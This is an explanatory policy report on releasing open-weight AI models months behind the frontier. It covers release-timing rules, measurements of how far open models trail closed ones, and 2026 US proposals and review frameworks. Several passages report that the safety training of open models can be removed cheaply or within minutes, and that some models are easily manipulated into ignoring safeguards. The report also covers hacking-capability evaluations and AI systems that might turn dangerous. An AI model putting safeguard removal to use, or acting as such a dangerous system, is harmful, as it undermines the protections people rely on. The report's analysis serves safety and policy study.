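# Releasing open-weight AI models a fixed step behind the frontier, for influence and for safety

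## What a lagged open-weight release is and what it is meant to achieve

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. In a lagged open-weight release, a company or state deliberately waits to publish a model's weights until the model is some months, or one generation, behind the best. The idea gained support in the United States in 2025 and 2026, as Chinese companies became the main suppliers of capable open-weight models. Supporters hope that foreign developers will build on the releasing company's or state's technology, and that the most dangerous capabilities will stay closed long enough for others to prepare.

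### What weights are, and why nobody can take them back

Weights are the numbers inside a model that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets them, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence on AI risks. The weights are stored as files. Those of DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, take up about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code, so a user can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For that reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer the term "open-weight" to "open-source".

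Most people use the strongest models through a hosted service, where the model stays on the company's computers and customers pay for answers to their requests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that such a service does not allow but that users can do if they hold the weights: keep sensitive data in the building, keep the version from changing without notice, and fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) without restriction. A small enough model also works without an internet connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis where there is no signal.

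Downloading an open-weight model is often free, but running a large one is not. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Solaiman and colleagues estimate cost about $200,000, not including servers. Many users therefore rent an open model from a cloud company. They still benefit from the open weights, because any company with servers can offer the same model, and a customer who dislikes one host can move to another.

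A downloaded model also keeps working even if its maker, or its maker's government, wants it to stop. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two hosted models from the American company Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Fortune (2026) judged that by then potential customers had seen that it might be unwise to rely on American frontier models for anything essential, and that more businesses were talking about open ones. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) had already described open Chinese models as an attractive alternative to a contract with a US provider for countries that want more control over vital technology.

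The independence that attracts these users also removes the means of stopping misuse. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that the company loses these controls over every downloaded copy. OpenAI (2024) told the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. A model's trained refusals also do not hold for long once the weights are public. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

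Publishing a model's weights comes with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete their copy of a file, which stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy that somebody has uploaded elsewhere or kept at home. Licences give the developer little control. Some set conditions on commercial use, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that much of this has never been tested in court, and Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. Supporters of open release accept all this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by well over a hundred technology companies and investors, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions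 are hard to trace. When to publish is therefore the last decision the developer fully controls, which is why proposals for a middle way between open and closed release often focus on timing.

### The frontier and the lag

The frontier is the most capable model, or group of models, that exists at a given date. It moves with each major release. Outsiders can see only the public part of it, because the leading companies use stronger models internally before they sell them.

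The lag is the time between the first model to reach a level of capability and the first open-weight model to reach it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures it in days, from the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public. By his count, the best open model was about three months behind on 3 December 2026, though companies may have privately reached the same scores earlier.

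Users and attackers can choose the best open model available, whoever made it, so the effective lag behind the frontier depends on the developer that publishes soonest. A cautious company can double its own delay without changing that lag.

### Three rules for letting the weights go

A company that wants its open-weight releases to stay a step behind the frontier needs a rule for when to publish. Suppose it starts selling access to a model in January, a foreign rival publishes the weights of an equally strong model in June, and the company deploys its model's successor in September.

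Under a fixed-time rule, the company publishes the weights a set number of months after the model's first release, so a twelve-month lag means the following January. Under a one-generation rule, it publishes once the successor is in service, which means September. Under a ceiling rule, it publishes only models no more capable than a rival's existing open models, so it can publish the weights as soon as the rival releases its model in June.

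| Rule | What frees the weights | Date in the example | Months after first sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | A rival publishes an equally strong open model | June | 5 |
| One-generation | The company's successor enters service | September | 8 |
| Fixed-time (twelve months) | The calendar | January of the next year | 12 |

The order of the release dates depends on the numbers in the example. A fixed-time rule of three months would release the weights in April, before either of the other rules. Whatever the numbers, the rules differ in who controls when the weights are released.

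A fixed-time rule sets the release date in advance, so outsiders can plan around it. This predictability is the main attraction of the scheme in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The paper argues that developers turn to Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs. Under its proposal, companies that want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The weakness of a fixed interval is that the pace of progress varies, so twelve months may cover one generation of models in a slow period and three in a fast one.

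A one-generation rule adjusts for that, and it protects the company's income because the company gives away a model that is no longer its main product. But it ties the delay to the company's own pace, so the faster capabilities advance, the less time people have to prepare for them. If the successor had arrived in March, the company would have released the weights then, after two months and well ahead of the rival's.

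Under the ceiling rule, the company's releases depend on its rival's. If the rival publishes nothing, neither does the company, and if two suppliers each tied themselves to the other's open models, both would stop. The rule's advantage is that each release should add little danger to what already exists. Specialists call this added danger marginal risk. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, contains similar reasoning. Before the company published its model Inkling, outside testers looked for capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models made possible, and reported none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. The rule also depends on how "equal strength" is measured, because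 two models with the same average score may differ a good deal in their ability to find software flaws or to advise on a pathogen.

In the example, anyone can download a model of this strength from June onward, whichever rule the company follows, so the effective lag is five months in all three cases. Under the fixed-time rule, the company waits another seven months, which keeps its model from potential users but withholds very little from attackers.

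### Influence and safety

The US government made the case for open models as a source of influence in its *2025 AI Action Plan*. It said they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values". The venture capital firm a16z, which has money in the industry, argues that whoever supplies the infrastructure can influence the technology's direction and the incentives and norms that go with it. It points to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, which had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026.

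A download count is evidence of popularity, but weaker evidence of influence and weaker still of leverage, meaning a supplier's ability to change a recipient's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold supply. Engineers in Nairobi or Jakarta who learn their trade on an American model may well prefer American tools later, but this puts their governments under no obligation to the United States.

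The safety purpose is to give society time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads. Reaching the frontier costs more each year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so work that once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner concludes that trying to deny access permanently will fail, and that societies should use the interval before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies could use it to train power grid operators, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. For this reason, Toner values the existing practice of releasing open equivalents months or years after closed models. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*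 makes a similar point about AI systems that might themselves turn dangerous. If the closed models are about six months ahead and under control, people have six months to get warning and plan.

Influence favours an earlier release and safety a later one. Developers who choose a model in summer will mostly take the best one they can get, then write software around it and train their staff on it. In the example, the twelve-month rule leaves the rival as the only open supplier at that level from June to January. To gain influence, the company should therefore publish by June, and preferably earlier. But waiting until the slowest defence is ready, as safety requires, may take far longer than any of the rules allows. In a July 2026 piece for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defence against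 such a weapon is "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

Some supporters of open models deny that there is a conflict. The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and that scrutiny by many outsiders makes a model safer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to holding open models back because of speculative risks. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, warns that the United States will cede the global ecosystem to China unless it develops safer open models. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders, and wants testing before release to settle the matter.

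The right delay probably differs from field to field. In software security, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair a flaw, so early access is valuable. Defence takes longer in biology, because a vaccine designed with a model's help still has to be tested and manufactured. If so, a single delay for a whole model will be too long for some of its capabilities and too short for others.

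An older custom in computer security handles the delay better. Researchers who find a flaw keep it secret for a time so that defenders can repair it, a comparison OpenAI drew in its 2024 submission. The three release rules depend instead on the calendar, the company's next product and a rival's decisions, and none of them requires a defence to be ready first.

### The precedent of degraded exports

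No government has yet run a lagged release policy for long enough to show results. The closest historical practice is the degraded export, in which a supplier sells an older or deliberately weakened version of a weapon or technology abroad. Soviet factories built tanks to a lower standard for foreign armies. American companies sold software with weaker encryption overseas in the 1990s and, more recently, slower AI chips to China. Much like today's supporters of lagged release, the sellers wanted customers to rely on them while they kept an advantage over those customers.

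Open-weight models differ from exported weapons in two ways, and both weaken the case for lagged releases. A supplier can ground a foreign air force by withholding spare parts for its fighter aircraft, but weights do not wear out and need nothing from their maker, so the supplier loses that source of leverage. A tank goes to one army, while anyone who has a set of weights can copy it without limit. The supplier therefore cannot sell a good version to an ally and a poor one to an adversary, and a gap is harder to keep. It can still withhold little except the next model, and a company that has promised to release its models on a schedule has given up most of that threat too.

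Even so, the old cases have known outcomes, which the AI debate lacks. Three questions apply to each case. Did the gap last, or did the recipient or a competing seller close it? Did recipients accept the weaker version, improve it, copy it or buy elsewhere? Did dependence on the supplier give it any leverage over the recipients' actions?

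## How far open models trail the frontier, and how the gap is measured

Measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Most results fall between three and eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test, since the same open model can look two months behind on one set of problems and eight months behind on another.

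### Counting back from a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing models, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. The lag is the date an open model's weights came out minus the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated this lag for the 23 of 324 open models that scored higher than every earlier open model. The other 301 don't matter for the lag because users already had an open model that scored at least as high.

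The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In Raschka's comparison, the model scored 337 on an index designed to compare models across several years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag only on release day therefore gives a lower figure than averaging it over every day of the year.

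The lag in months is different from the gap in points between open models and the best model available. On 3 December the best model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, 31 more than the best open model. Nobody can yet say how many months that gap represents, because that depends on when an open model reaches 368.

The capability gap represented by a month's lag depends on the pace of progress. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

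All these counts start when a company releases a closed model, which may be long after it finished training the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before its release. It also assumes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Fable to the public. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model in Raschka's comparison, matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. If Anthropic already had a model of that strength in February, the full lag was about 289 days, or nine and a half months instead of under six.

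The lag behind publicly available models is the relevant measure for influence, since foreign customers cannot choose an unreleased model. The longer lag behind unreleased models matters for safety, but only the company and those it gives early access benefit from the extra months.

### What the measurements found

The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open models trailed the frontier by three months on average on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap in score was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Because the first average covered almost three years and the second only five months, they are weak evidence that the gap was widening. According to Mozilla, the gap on the same index was 5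 points on 1 September.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error in the scores, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. This standard is lenient toward open models. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

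Tests of hacking ability give somewhat longer lags than the general indexes. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models and found a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

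AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The second was a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into and move through without help. One of them, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. A model may also stall in such a network because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the skill to carry out the next step.

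AISI cautioned against using its result to predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. An early comparison, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed Moonshot's new open model significantly below the latest closed ones. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests models.

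Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did better. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, and Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with open models. Epoch's researchers reached a similar result in October. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, close to when Mythos Preview was announced, so this estimate need not conflict with the five-month figure.

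Open models also have a longer lag on at least one test outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap can depend heavily on the test. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

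CAISI had committed to a set of tests before it saw the results. It used a method from educational testing that gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models across 16 benchmarks, which put every model on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

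CAISI (2026) found a smaller lag for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

| Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, as reported by CAISI | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index, yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | 5 |
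| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields combined, CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General index, yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks, AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Five fields combined, CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks, AISI | just under 7 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether the test questions are public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch's explanation is that open developers probably work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. If so, the private tests better reflect the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work.

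Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look weaker than it is. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and reproducing the developer's own GPQA-Diamond score. Some supposedly private tests have been partly exposed to developers of closed models, which would raise those models' scores.

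It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's figures for the gap in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already cited outside data in which the general gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open developers took to match the first leading closed model of each period. Open developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which began the period of models that reason at length before answering. They took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, in the period of models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each period. But they measured only the time to match each period's first model, and leading closed models had improved further by then.

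On the index that yaroslavvb used, the widest gap was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was narrowest a month later, around the release of DeepSeek R1, and has been wider since. The two results differ partly because R1 was a much stronger model than V3. The index also relies on today's hard problems, so its scores for older models are low and noisy.

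A forecast from June 2026 shows the danger of relying on one index. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on a popular index and found that it would reach zero on that date. He doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's count of the lag on a related index was 93 days.

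Tests of a particular danger are better evidence for decisions about that danger than any general index. Hacking has the most careful tests, and in the 2026 results open models trail the frontier by four to seven months.

### What moves the lag

Computing power is the most obvious advantage of the leading closed developers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it marks that figure as speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth as many. Yet Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and the two scored 148 and 150 on Epoch's index, a difference within the margin of error. xAI may have used more than eighty times as much computing for Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored 147. More computing power probably helps a company reach a new level first, but a follower can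 reach the same level with far less.

Followers can do this partly because they learn from published research and from the leader's products. Cloutier and colleagues describe a repeated cycle in which one company makes an advance and sells it, and its rivals work out the method and copy it. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer a question. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, and 130 days later DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also learn from a successful product which of many possible research directions is worth their money.

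The third cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies part of its ability at lower cost. How much distillation contributes is in dispute. Cloutier and colleagues treat it as speeding up copying that would happen anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3, which did well for an open model, did poorly at building attacks on software. That would make sense if a distilled model mainly learns what appears in the stronger model's outputs, because closed models often refuse to help with attacks and so produce few examples of them.

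The weak results on private tests fit this account and Epoch's explanation equally well. A developer that trained heavily on problems resembling public benchmarks would show the same pattern without copying anyone's outputs.

GLM-5.3 is harder to interpret. Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview, which limits how much Z.ai could have learned from its outputs, yet GLM-5.3 had similar abilities within about five months. This suggests that Z.ai had other ways to catch up. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5 since late April and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so other strong models were available to learn from for part of that time. Settling how much a rival's outputs helped would require training two otherwise identical models, one with those outputs and one without.

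If followers catch up mainly through distillation, closed companies can lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who harvest outputs in bulk. Such blocking will gain little time if followers rely mainly on published methods and their own research.

### The effective lag

Suppose three developers will each publish an open model of a given capability. The first will do so 12 months after a closed model reached that level, the second after 9 months and the third after 5. The effective lag, which the earliest publisher sets, is the smallest of the three numbers:

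L = min(12, 9, 5) = 5 months

Changing one of the numbers affects L only if it changes the minimum.

| What changes | Publication dates in months | Effective lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 9, 5 | 5 |
| The slowest developer waits another year | 24, 9, 5 | 5 |
| The slowest developer publishes after 3 months | 3, 9, 5 | 3 |
| The earliest developer waits 2 months longer | 12, 9, 7 | 7 |
| The earliest developer waits 6 months longer | 12, 9, 11 | 9 |
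| The earliest developer withdraws | 12, 9 | 9 |
| The two earliest developers withdraw | 12 | 12 |

The lag would not change if the slowest developer held back, but it would fall to three months if that developer hurried. The earliest publisher can add at most four months by waiting, because the second developer publishes in month 9 regardless. Both would have to hold back to keep the capability closed for a full year.

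In Raschka's figures, the strongest open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese. Talks in Beijing about restricting models make its withdrawal conceivable. Without it, the lag that day would have been 177 days instead of 93, if the next-best open model was Amazon's Ergo. Other Chinese models may rank between the two, so 177 is an upper limit.

The gain of 84 days overstates how long the withdrawal would have delayed open access to Fable 5's level of capability. Ergo reached that level on 1 December, 27 days after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a withdrawal would have kept that level closed for at most 27 more days. Ergo had not reached the higher level of Fable 5.1, so the extra delay at that level would have lasted until somebody else published a model that strong.

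The formula assumes that each developer's date is independent of the others, which is only roughly true. The nine-month developer may have been learning from the five-month developer's weights and papers, and in that case the five-month developer's withdrawal would slow it down too. But the withdrawal would also leave many users looking for a replacement for the leading open model, and another company might publish sooner to win them.

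Some users have to wait longer than the formula predicts. A person who wants to run a model at home needs one small enough for a gaming computer, and Epoch found in August 2025 that such models matched the frontier within a year. Renting larger machines avoids most of that extra delay, often at a low price. AISI estimated that one full attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

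The minimum must also be calculated separately for each capability. The first developer to publish a strong programming model may be late to publish one that can advise on a pathogen, so a company whose restraint makes no difference in one field could still set the effective lag in another.

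## Proposals in Washington to cap or schedule open releases

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* described open models as having "geostrategic value" and left each developer to decide whether to publish. It set no limit on how capable an open model could be and no dates for releasing one. It called for the government to help open developers get computing power and to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use their models. The plan relied on steps the executive branch could take without new laws.

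A 2025 research paper proposed a law requiring companies to publish small versions of their models. In July 2026 the White House was considering a cap on open releases, tied to the leading Chinese models. In October the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposed a release schedule in exchange for antitrust protection.

### A ceiling at the Chinese level

Brookings expects American open models to spread widely if they match or beat the Chinese ones. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner warns that countries that want AI under their own control will build on Chinese technology if the US government restricts American open models.

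On 13 July 2026 the Washington Post reported on a White House idea that would make it easier to release American open models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese ones. The attraction of this ceiling rule is that an American release would win users without giving away anything a Chinese company had not already published. The United States has applied similar reasoning to missile exports, withholding some types until a rival had them.

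The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* supports the idea's premise by pointing out that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers. It also argues that making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model's text cannot supply. That argument would justify releases above the Chinese level too, so it goes further than the case for a ceiling requires. It is weaker for hacking, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself.

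To apply a ceiling, officials have to measure the Chinese level, and measurements of a single model can differ widely, as they did for GLM-5.2, released on 13 June 2026. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* put it within one percentage point of the leading American models. A cybersecurity firm reportedly found it equal to Anthropic's Mythos, a claim Fortune relayed with reservations. In AISI's narrow hacking tests, it matched the older Opus 4.6. If officials had accepted the security firm's result, American companies could have published models as good at hacking as one the government had put under export controls that month.

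The people who supply the measurements may also have a stake in the results. Companies that want to release open models gain from a high estimate of Chinese models' ability, while companies that sell closed models gain from a low one. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would be the obvious neutral evaluator, but it combines several fields into a single score, and a cap meant to prevent new dangers would need a separate score for each dangerous capability.

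The level also rises quickly. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, four days after the Post's report, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. GLM-5.3 raised the level again in August, at least in hacking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. The level therefore rose three times in the 144 days after GLM-5.2's release, or about once every seven weeks. An official measurement that took two months would often be out of date when published, though it would err on the side of caution because an old reading sets the ceiling too low.

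The ceiling would have changed little for most American companies that publish weights. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, a New York company, had pitched its own framework for open models to the administration. Reflection released its first model, Beam, on 5 October. In the company's own tests, Beam scored about the same as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026). Amazon's Ergo also ranked below the best Chinese open model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models well above the Chinese level, so a ceiling would limit what they could publish. But it wouldn't require them to publish anything, and they have commercial reasons to keep their strong models closed.

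### Whether matching a rival helps the rival

Publishing an American model's weights could also help Chinese developers build their next model. Developers who hold the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, while customers of a hosted model normally see only its answers. Training on those probabilities gives the new model more information per example, and nobody can detect it or stop it by closing the developer's account.

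A rival probably gains little from an American model that is no stronger than its own. But two models with equal average scores can have different strengths, and each developer can learn from the other's. A ceiling on capability would also not account for efficiency. Reflection says Beam is three to four times more efficient than other Western open models. That advantage is worth most to a rival that is short of chips. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that computing power is now the deciding factor in the race, and that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can.

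A small gain can add up over repeated releases. Suppose each new Chinese model improves by 20 points through its developer's own work and by another 2 because the developer could study American weights. After five rounds, the ceiling would have risen by 110 points instead of 100. Every American release would have obeyed the rule, but together they would have raised the level of capability that anyone can download. The actual gain from studying American weights is unknown. American developers can also study Chinese weights, so a full account would have to subtract what they learn.

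### The August exemption

The administration was divided over Chinese open models in July. Some officials had already tried to keep them out of the United States, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off unlicensed American access to their models. The release of Kimi K3 revived those efforts.

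By late July the administration backed open weights but accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his agency viewed Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Critics quoted in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) feared that this approach could lead to restrictions even on open models made without distillation. Signatories of the industry letter led by Microsoft asked for targeted laws against unlawful copying, arguing that every major laboratory uses distillation.

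On 4 August officials showed AI companies a framework for reviewing powerful models before release. It followed an executive order of 2 June that lets the government examine such models for up to 30 days. The order, as quoted by California Insider, states that it does not create a mandatory licence or clearance requirement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

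*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described the test as using benchmarks to measure hacking and cybersecurity skill. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The first three had all sent edits to a draft in late July, according to Fortune (2026).

The exemption is more generous to American open models than the ceiling would have been. A ceiling eases release only up to the Chinese level, whereas the August framework lets developers publish at any level without a delay or a federal test. This makes little practical difference as long as American open models remain well behind the closed ones. It would matter if a company published the weights of a frontier model, because the company would avoid the review it would have faced for selling access to the same model, even though nobody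 can reverse the release of weights.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any reason to supervise closed models applies to open ones too. Its opponents reply that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. This is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but the review is still worth doing because testers can remove them too and measure what the model can do.

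Officials may still extend the review to open-weight models. They told companies at the August meeting that they were considering it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, added that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jumped. Such a rule would be another ceiling, set relative to the American closed frontier instead of the best Chinese open model.

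The framework doesn't cover Chinese developers, because it relies on American companies to cooperate voluntarily. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework can affect how soon American companies release weights, but it can't change the effective lag as long as Chinese companies release theirs sooner.

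Outsiders cannot easily check how officials apply the exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, noted that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI. The omission seems inconsistent with the Action Plan, which had described open-weight AI as strategically valuable.

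Congress could replace the voluntary framework with binding rules. Whether a bill applied to open models would depend largely on how it defined a covered model. A definition based on capability or training cost would include them, while one that copied the framework's "closed-source" wording would not. The companies with most to say about that definition also compete with open models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models erode their commercial advantage. Their warnings may still be correct, but legislators have reason to want independent evidence.

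### Antitrust protection in return for a schedule

Exempting open models from review does not make anyone publish them. In the Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggest a way to persuade the leading closed companies to do so. These companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability if they cooperate on security threats. In return for this safe harbour, they would publish capable open models on a schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

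The three researchers think Chinese models succeed today largely on price. Competition among the cloud companies that host them, such as Amazon and Together AI, pushes the price down toward the cost of computing. Regular American releases would bring similar competition to American models and give developers an alternative to Chinese models, which independent testers have found much easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards.

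The leading companies do not publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The proposal would let them work together to protect their frontier models. For example, two companies could compare records and discover that one customer was harvesting answers from both. At present, each company's lawyers might forbid sharing those records.

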